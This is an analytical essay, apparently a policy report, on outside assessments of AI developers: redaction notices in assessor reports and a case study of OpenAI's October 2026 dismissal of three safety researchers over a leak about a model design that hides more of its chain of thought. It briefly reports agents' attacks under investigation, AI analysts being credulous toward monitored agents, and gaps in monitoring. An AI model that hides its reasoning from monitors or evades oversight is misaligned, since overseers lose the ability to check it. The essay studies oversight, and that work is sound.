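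With notices, readers can rely on the 64 of the 95 reports that carry none, because those hide nothing. Of the 31 that carry one, 15 (about 48%) hide a problem. A developer that redacts for good reasons now looks suspicious, so it has an incentive to redact less.

It also has a reason to want the assessor to explain the removal. If the assessor has read the missing passage and can state that it doesn't change the conclusion, as METR did for the Hugging Face report, readers can distinguish the 16 harmless cases from the 15 others. The statement is only as reliable as the assessor's judgement and independence, but readers learn far more from it than from a black bar. Anthropic's terms also let METR say that a redaction was unjustified, which discourages abusive redactions even if the text stays hidden.

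If OpenAI removes the extract that supports a finding, none of this lets other researchers check whether Apollo read it correctly. They have to take the conclusion on trust, which matters because transcripts are easy to misread. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called its AI analysts "very credulous" towards the agents they were examining.

A notice also covers only what the assessor knows about. Suppose the developers in the example respond to the notices by withholding the 15 awkward pieces of evidence before the assessors see them. Those 15 reports then appear without a notice, alongside the 64 honest ones. Readers who trust reports without a notice would be misled by 15 of 79, or about 19%, compared with 16% when there were no notices.

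The right to describe limits on access closes part of this gap. Apollo can list questions it couldn't assess, and METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. But an assessor can report that it was refused a record only if it knew the record existed and asked for it, so a first-day list of file hashes would make a notice much stronger.

A company can also withdraw from an assessment before there is anything to publish. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, participants could not veto publication, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR let each company exit silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. A reader of the report can't tell whether a company withdrew because it disliked what METR was finding. METR acknowledged this weakness,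 and presumably accepted it because companies would not have joined otherwise. A clause letting the assessor name any company that withdraws would fix the problem, but fewer companies would take part.

A notice that the developer declined to attest to a witness's statement can harm the witness by helping a manager identify them. If the assessor spoke to six approved employees about an alert, the manager knows the statement came from one of the six and may guess which one. The assessor can reduce this risk by grouping all declined attestations in one sentence at the end of the report, without saying what they concerned, but readers then learn less about how the refusals limit the conclusions.

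Disclosing that findings were withheld also doesn't make publication timely. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about access and redactions. The summary of the monitoring pilot appeared more than ten weeks after the work ended. A delay of that length need not be a sign of bad faith, because it takes time to review a text for secrets and repair any flaw it describes. But if an assessor in the hypothetical case finished its work tomorrow and the developer took ten weeks to agree on the redactions, the public would not see even a candid notice of withholding until about a month after the model's release.

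## Trust after a leak investigation: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

No matter what a developer lets outside assessors publish, they depend on employees who are willing to talk, and employees notice what happens to colleagues who did. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after a leak investigation. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three for raising safety concerns, but they don't believe it. Outsiders can't settle this, because most of the evidence is in OpenAI's files and on private phones. They can see more clearly how the secrecy affected people who had no part in the case.

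### From a press report to three dismissals

The leak concerned a question the three had worked on for years. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak were lead authors of a paper arguing that the industry should preserve this source of evidence. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down.

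Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build these designs. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the version he gave Greenblatt.

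On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was looking for the source. Its security investigators questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set these messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

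About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord committing developers to outside assessment.

The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations. The three published the letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals in a statement the next day.

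*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats led by Representative Casar wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, requesting answers by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. As of December 2026, there is no known published reply and no known lawsuit by the three. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, California's suit of 16 November concerns the agents' attacks.

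### Two accounts

| Point | OpenAI | The three researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They broke clear policies on handling it, more than once | They never shared it with anyone outside | Disputed |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are basic security practice | Use undisputed, weight unknown |
| An executive's inbox | The access itself was not a problem | Wang opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Access undisputed, alleged offence unknown |
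| Explanation | The investigation found more than their letter covers | They received spoken reasons and nothing in writing | OpenAI is not known to have contradicted this |
| Motive | Not about raising concerns or speaking out | The stated reasons were a pretext | Disputed |
| Source of the 1 September report | The statement of 9 October does not accuse them | They were not the source and don't know who was | Unknown |

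OpenAI has added to its explanation of the dismissals without describing a specific act. In its first statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company mentioned "accessing and handling" sensitive information outside established procedures. It told NPR that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. In its 9 October statement, printed by Financial Express, it referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". These descriptions are consistent with one another, and they could cover anything from careless use of an app to deliberate disclosure of a model's design.

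The researchers' account also has gaps. They wrote that they had heard rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, and that nobody had ever put this allegation to them. They called it a mistaken assumption but did not describe the memo. Korbak first said that OpenAI had given him one reason, the way he communicated with METR. He later told the Wall Street Journal that it had mentioned "unsanctioned channels", and he and Balesni said that leaders had cited the disappearing messages. These could well be fuller descriptions of the same reason.

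Their denial that they ever shared confidential information is also hard to take literally in Korbak's case, because his job was to help METR understand records that OpenAI had not published. He presumably means that he shared nothing without permission. If so, he and OpenAI may agree on much of what he sent but disagree about what the permission covered.

The identities of the dismissed employees are weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. All three had pressed the company on safety, and Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development. But the employees who talk most to outside safety researchers about model designs are also the obvious suspects when a design leaks, and they tend to be outspoken. Investigators acting in good faith would have started with much the same people as investigators looking for a pretext. The treatment of the "others" whom the security team questioned would be better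 evidence. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the pretext theory would be much stronger.

The law would not necessarily protect the three even if their contact with METR had contributed to the decision, because California's whistleblower laws do not list assessors among the recipients of protected disclosures. They would have a better claim if OpenAI had punished them for warnings they gave its own executives, but only if those warnings met the conditions of SB 53 or section 1102.5.

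### What an employer may ask about a personal phone

Section 980 of California's Labor Code restricts employers' access to employees' personal accounts. It defines "social media" to include text messages, instant messages and email, so it covers Signal chats. An employer may not require or ask an employee to hand over a password for a personal account, open the account in front of a manager, or reveal what is in it.

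An exception for investigations lets an employer ask an employee to disclose personal content if it reasonably believes the content is relevant to an allegation of misconduct or lawbreaking. The employer may use the content only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI was therefore probably allowed to ask for the chats with Greenblatt if it had reasonable grounds to suspect him or the researchers.

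Asking someone to unlock the whole phone is riskier. The exception refers to divulging content, and the separate ban on making an employee open an account in the employer's presence does not refer to that exception. A request for every message to one person in August is much easier to defend than a request to look through the phone while its owner is present. California's constitution also protects privacy against private employers. Courts weigh the seriousness of an intrusion against the employer's reasons for it, and a narrow request is both less intrusive and easier to justify.

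The limit on use could also matter. Suppose investigators look for a leaked design, find none, and notice that the employee has set her messages to disappear. The company could argue that her use of an unapproved channel belongs to the same investigation. She could answer that the company obtained the chats to investigate one offence and punished her for another. OpenAI's reasons are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

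Section 980 forbids an employer to punish an employee for refusing an unlawful request, but does not expressly protect her for refusing a lawful one. An employee who wants to refuse would have to guess in the meeting, usually without a lawyer, whether the investigators reasonably believed her chats were relevant.

A phone can also contain protected disclosures. If the engineer in the invented case had written to the attorney general's office from her phone, an investigator scrolling through her messages would learn that she had reported, and no promise of confidentiality could undo that. Investigators can avoid this by specifying in writing which correspondent and dates they need, then letting the employee export those messages herself. The weakness is that she could leave something out, though the other person in the chat often has a copy.

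### An approved contact on an unapproved channel

Permission to share information with an outsider has at least three parts: the person, the subject and the channel. OpenAI seems to have approved some people, subjects and channels here. It put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, which contracted Greenblatt to help it read the agents' transcripts. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal.

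Greenblatt also had two roles. As METR's contractor, he was entitled to see transcripts of the July attack. As a researcher at Redwood, he was campaigning against a type of model design that OpenAI regarded as one of its most closely guarded secrets. Korbak's job could include messaging him about the transcripts, but a message about the model design in the same chat could be a serious breach.

Balesni's proposal is harder to judge. He says he removed the secrets before sharing it, but OpenAI may still have thought it revealed too much. If a proposal urges companies not to build a certain kind of model, a well-informed reader may infer that someone is about to build one. However, Greenblatt had already written his own proposal, so he may have learned nothing new. Whether Balesni did wrong depends on exactly what OpenAI had authorised him to share, which no public document shows.

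In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the Hugging Face inquiry as unprecedented and say internal policies were "being developed in real time". OpenAI calls the policies it enforced "clear". Even if a general rule against giving secrets to outsiders is clear, an employee whose job is to explain secret records to an outsider can get little guidance from it.

OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. This is a good reason not to publish accusations against named people, which could also expose the company to a defamation claim. It is a weaker reason to tell colleagues nothing, since a company can say which rule someone broke without going through the evidence. It doesn't justify withholding the explanation from the dismissed employees, whose privacy the policy presumably protects. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send the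 three its specific concerns.

The company may have other motives for silence. A written explanation could become evidence in a lawsuit or reveal more about the leaked design. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI might be unable to explain itself for legal, ethical and practical reasons, even if it acted properly. He also recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, says the company told him explicitly what he had done. According to Free Press Journal, Aschenbrenner maintained that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse. A company could easily conclude from this that explaining less is safer, though one could also conclude that OpenAI should have had a better reason for the dismissal.

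Colleagues have to guess why the three were dismissed. Suppose that an employee thinks it equally likely that they lost their jobs for revealing a design, for using Signal, or for talking to assessors too often. She talks to METR every week, always on approved channels, and has never leaked anything. As far as she can tell, there is a one-in-three chance that her ordinary work could get her fired. If OpenAI had told staff that the three were dismissed for using Signal for company information, she could carry on, and a colleague who does use Signal would know to stop. The vague explanation deters both of them, although the company has no complaint about her.

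### Research on silence and explanations

Employees often kept quiet about concerns at work long before these dismissals. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they valued.

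The sample was small and the question covered a whole working life, so the 85% is not an estimate of how many concerns go unreported. But many employees are reluctant to speak up at any company, so fear among OpenAI employees in November would not prove that the dismissals had caused it. The finding on motives also means that a developer can truthfully promise never to dismiss anyone for raising concerns and still hear few of them.

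Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations help. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied a manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants. A third plant, where pay stayed the same, served as a comparison. Management explained the reasons at length and expressed regret at one of the plants with pay cuts, and said little at the other. Theft rose at both, but much less at the plant with the full explanation. With only three plants, local differences may have contributed to the result.

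*To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a later analysis of 54 independent samples, similarly found that explanations generally improved people's reactions to decisions, especially when the outcome was bad for them. This gives some support for providing written reasons, but most of the decisions in such studies are less hostile than a dismissal for misconduct, where the employee may dispute the entire explanation.

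*The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (Lind, Greenberg and colleagues, 2000) provides the closest evidence on dismissals, drawn from interviews with 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off. Brockner (2006), in *Why It's So Hard to Be Fair*, reports that only 1% of those who thought the process had been very fair filed a claim for wrongful termination, compared with 17% of those who thought it very unfair. The study did not assign people to fair and unfair procedures, so some may have called the process unfair because they were already angry about losing their job or had a good case. But the gap is large enough that a company should hesitate before withholding its reasons for fear of being sued.

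These results concern the people directly affected by the decision, but OpenAI also has to worry about the employees who remain. In three studies of job loss that Brockner and colleagues published in 1994, a bad outcome damaged people's trust in their employer less when the procedure was fair. This held both for employees who lost their jobs and for those who kept them. The remaining employees at OpenAI could respond similarly, though people who are laid off, unlike those dismissed after a leak investigation, aren't accused of wrongdoing.

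### Whether the dismissals frightened other staff

The direct evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from people with a stake in the dispute. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes a thread in which Wang warned remaining staff that they "could be next, without being told why". Former employees made similar predictions. Any of them may be right, but their predictions don't measure how afraid staff are, and repeating such a warning can itself frighten people.

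Mowshowitz noted that people working at OpenAI had not commented on the dispute. Their silence is weak evidence for any one explanation, because they may have been afraid, been told by the company's lawyers not to comment, believed the three deserved to be dismissed, or not known the facts.

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is that its staff had openly criticised it before. The three researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the petition for slower development, and there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. This makes it less plausible that OpenAI punishes criticism as such. The evidence is less informative about private contact with outside researchers, which the leak investigation examined, and does not show how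 employees behaved after 1 October.

People stop speaking up out of fear, but also because they think warnings achieve nothing. Constantin reports that, according to the House Democrats, two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Employees who hear of that exchange may conclude that warnings are useless, which would keep them quiet even if OpenAI had never dismissed anyone.

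OpenAI could test for a chilling effect with figures it probably has. Suppose that teams who work with assessors raised 30 safety concerns in the quarter before the dismissals and 18 in the quarter after, a fall of 40%, while reports from other teams fell by 10%, from 50 to 45. The difference would suggest that something had affected the first group in particular, but the cause could still be harmless. OpenAI has paused much of the work on its most capable models, so teams that deal with assessors may have had less to report.

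A shift from named to anonymous reports would be stronger evidence of a chilling effect, because a pause in training gives nobody a reason to hide their name. Assessors can also collect evidence that the company doesn't control by counting how many approved employees decline an interview, ask for a manager to be present, or answer only in writing. METR has worked with OpenAI before and after the dismissals, so it is well placed to notice a change. No such figures are public, so a chilling effect is plausible but unproven.

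### The company's case for secrecy

OpenAI argued in its statement that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust", and the claim has merit. Researchers post unfinished ideas and embarrassing results in channels with dozens of members because they expect what they post to stay there. If the ideas appear in the press, the company will move such discussions into smaller groups. Safety researchers are likely to be among those who lose access, because they aren't building the designs they need to know about.

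The three dismissed researchers offer some support for this argument. They wrote that the 1 September report had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable models. Such an agreement requires rivals to tell one another roughly what they are working on, which they won't do if they expect to read about it in the news.

Other people want these secrets for worse purposes. Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. A company that has just been bugged will also take it more seriously when a researcher talks to an assessor, though that is a different problem.

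A company cannot exempt safety staff from its confidentiality rules. Anybody accused of leaking could then claim to have done it for the public good, and investigators would have to judge people's motives before they could protect a secret. OpenAI can reasonably say that a safety researcher who reveals a model design to an unauthorised person has broken the same rule as a salesman who does.

All this justifies rules against leaks and an investigation when one occurs. It does not show that the three broke those rules, and it gives OpenAI little reason to be vague afterwards. Employees who follow a confidentiality rule also have to trust the company to apply it honestly, and they can't judge whether it does if they never learn what the offence was. This is especially hard in Wang's case. She says she reported within minutes that she had opened the executive's email, and OpenAI says it forgives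 good-faith mistakes and had no problem with her access. Colleagues who have made a similar mistake can't tell from these statements whether to report it.

### What written rules would have settled

Better rules might have prevented much of the dispute about what the three were allowed to do, though they would not have identified the source of the report on Astra.

A rule on *approved channels* would name the systems on which staff may discuss company information with assessors, and tell them what to do when an assessor writes to them elsewhere. An employee could safely answer, "please send this to me on the shared workspace." With this rule, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal to arrange a meeting, and whether he could use it to discuss a transcript. The company would keep a record, and could investigate a leak without asking for anyone's phone unless it had reason to think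 someone had broken the rule.

A rule on *contact with assessors* would list the people and subjects it covers, and the exclusions. Anthropic's instruction to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures is a good start, because it makes sharing the default. But the rule also needs a way for staff to get permission when an exclusion might apply. Balesni's proposal was about architectures but supposedly contained no secrets, so reasonable people could disagree about whether such an exclusion covers it. If a named person had to approve or refuse the exact text within two working days, the author would have a written answer and the company would have a copy of what it approved.

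OpenAI's November agreements only partly fill this gap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise that assessors can talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, and Apollo's terms restrict these discussions to approved employees. The published terms do not specify which answers could get an approved engineer fired. The three had asked OpenAI to set this out so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". As of December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have published such rules, though it may have given them to staff.

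The company should give an employee written reasons before deciding whether to dismiss her. A page would identify the rule, what she allegedly did and when, and she would have a few days to respond. The company can suspend her access in the meantime if it fears another leak. The page can refer to "the design document of 12 August" without describing the design. In the OpenAI case, this would have let the three employees answer the allegation about the board-level memo, or shown that they had no answer. California generally lets private employers dismiss people without giving a reason, so a developer would have to promise this voluntarily. Former employees there can ask for a copy of their personnel records, but an investigation file held by the company's lawyers may be privileged.

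Remaining staff need much less detail. OpenAI could have told them, "We dismissed three people for sending confidential design information to someone who was not authorised to receive it", without naming anyone or revealing a secret. If it could not truthfully say something like that, its staff had good reason to worry.

An *independent reviewer* can address whether the company's stated reason for a dismissal was the real one, which no explanation from the company will settle. The reviewer could be a retired judge with permission to read everything, including the trade secrets and the chats. The investigators and any executive the employee had criticised should have no say in the appointment. Before the company dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern or worked with an assessor, the reviewer would check whether the rule existed in writing at the time, whether the evidence supports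 the charge, and how the company treated others who did the same. Staff would learn only the answers to these questions. If OpenAI was in the right, such a review would have helped it too, because at present it can only ask people to believe that it found something worse than the letter describes.

The company would still pay the reviewer, and reviewers who often disagree with the company may not be reappointed. A fixed term would reduce that problem, as would having the board's safety committee appoint the reviewer. A review would also take time, but OpenAI waited about a week between looking at the phones and dismissing the researchers, which was long enough for a reviewer to compare a few chats with a few written policies.

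These rules also need a start date. The three wrote that conduct "considered normal last month" could now end a career. If many people at OpenAI used Signal with outside researchers in August and nobody objected, a ban written in October should apply from October. The company could announce the ban, give staff two weeks to move their conversations and report any company information already on their phones, and discipline only those who carried on afterwards. It could still dismiss someone who had knowingly passed on a secret design in August, because that was already clearly forbidden.
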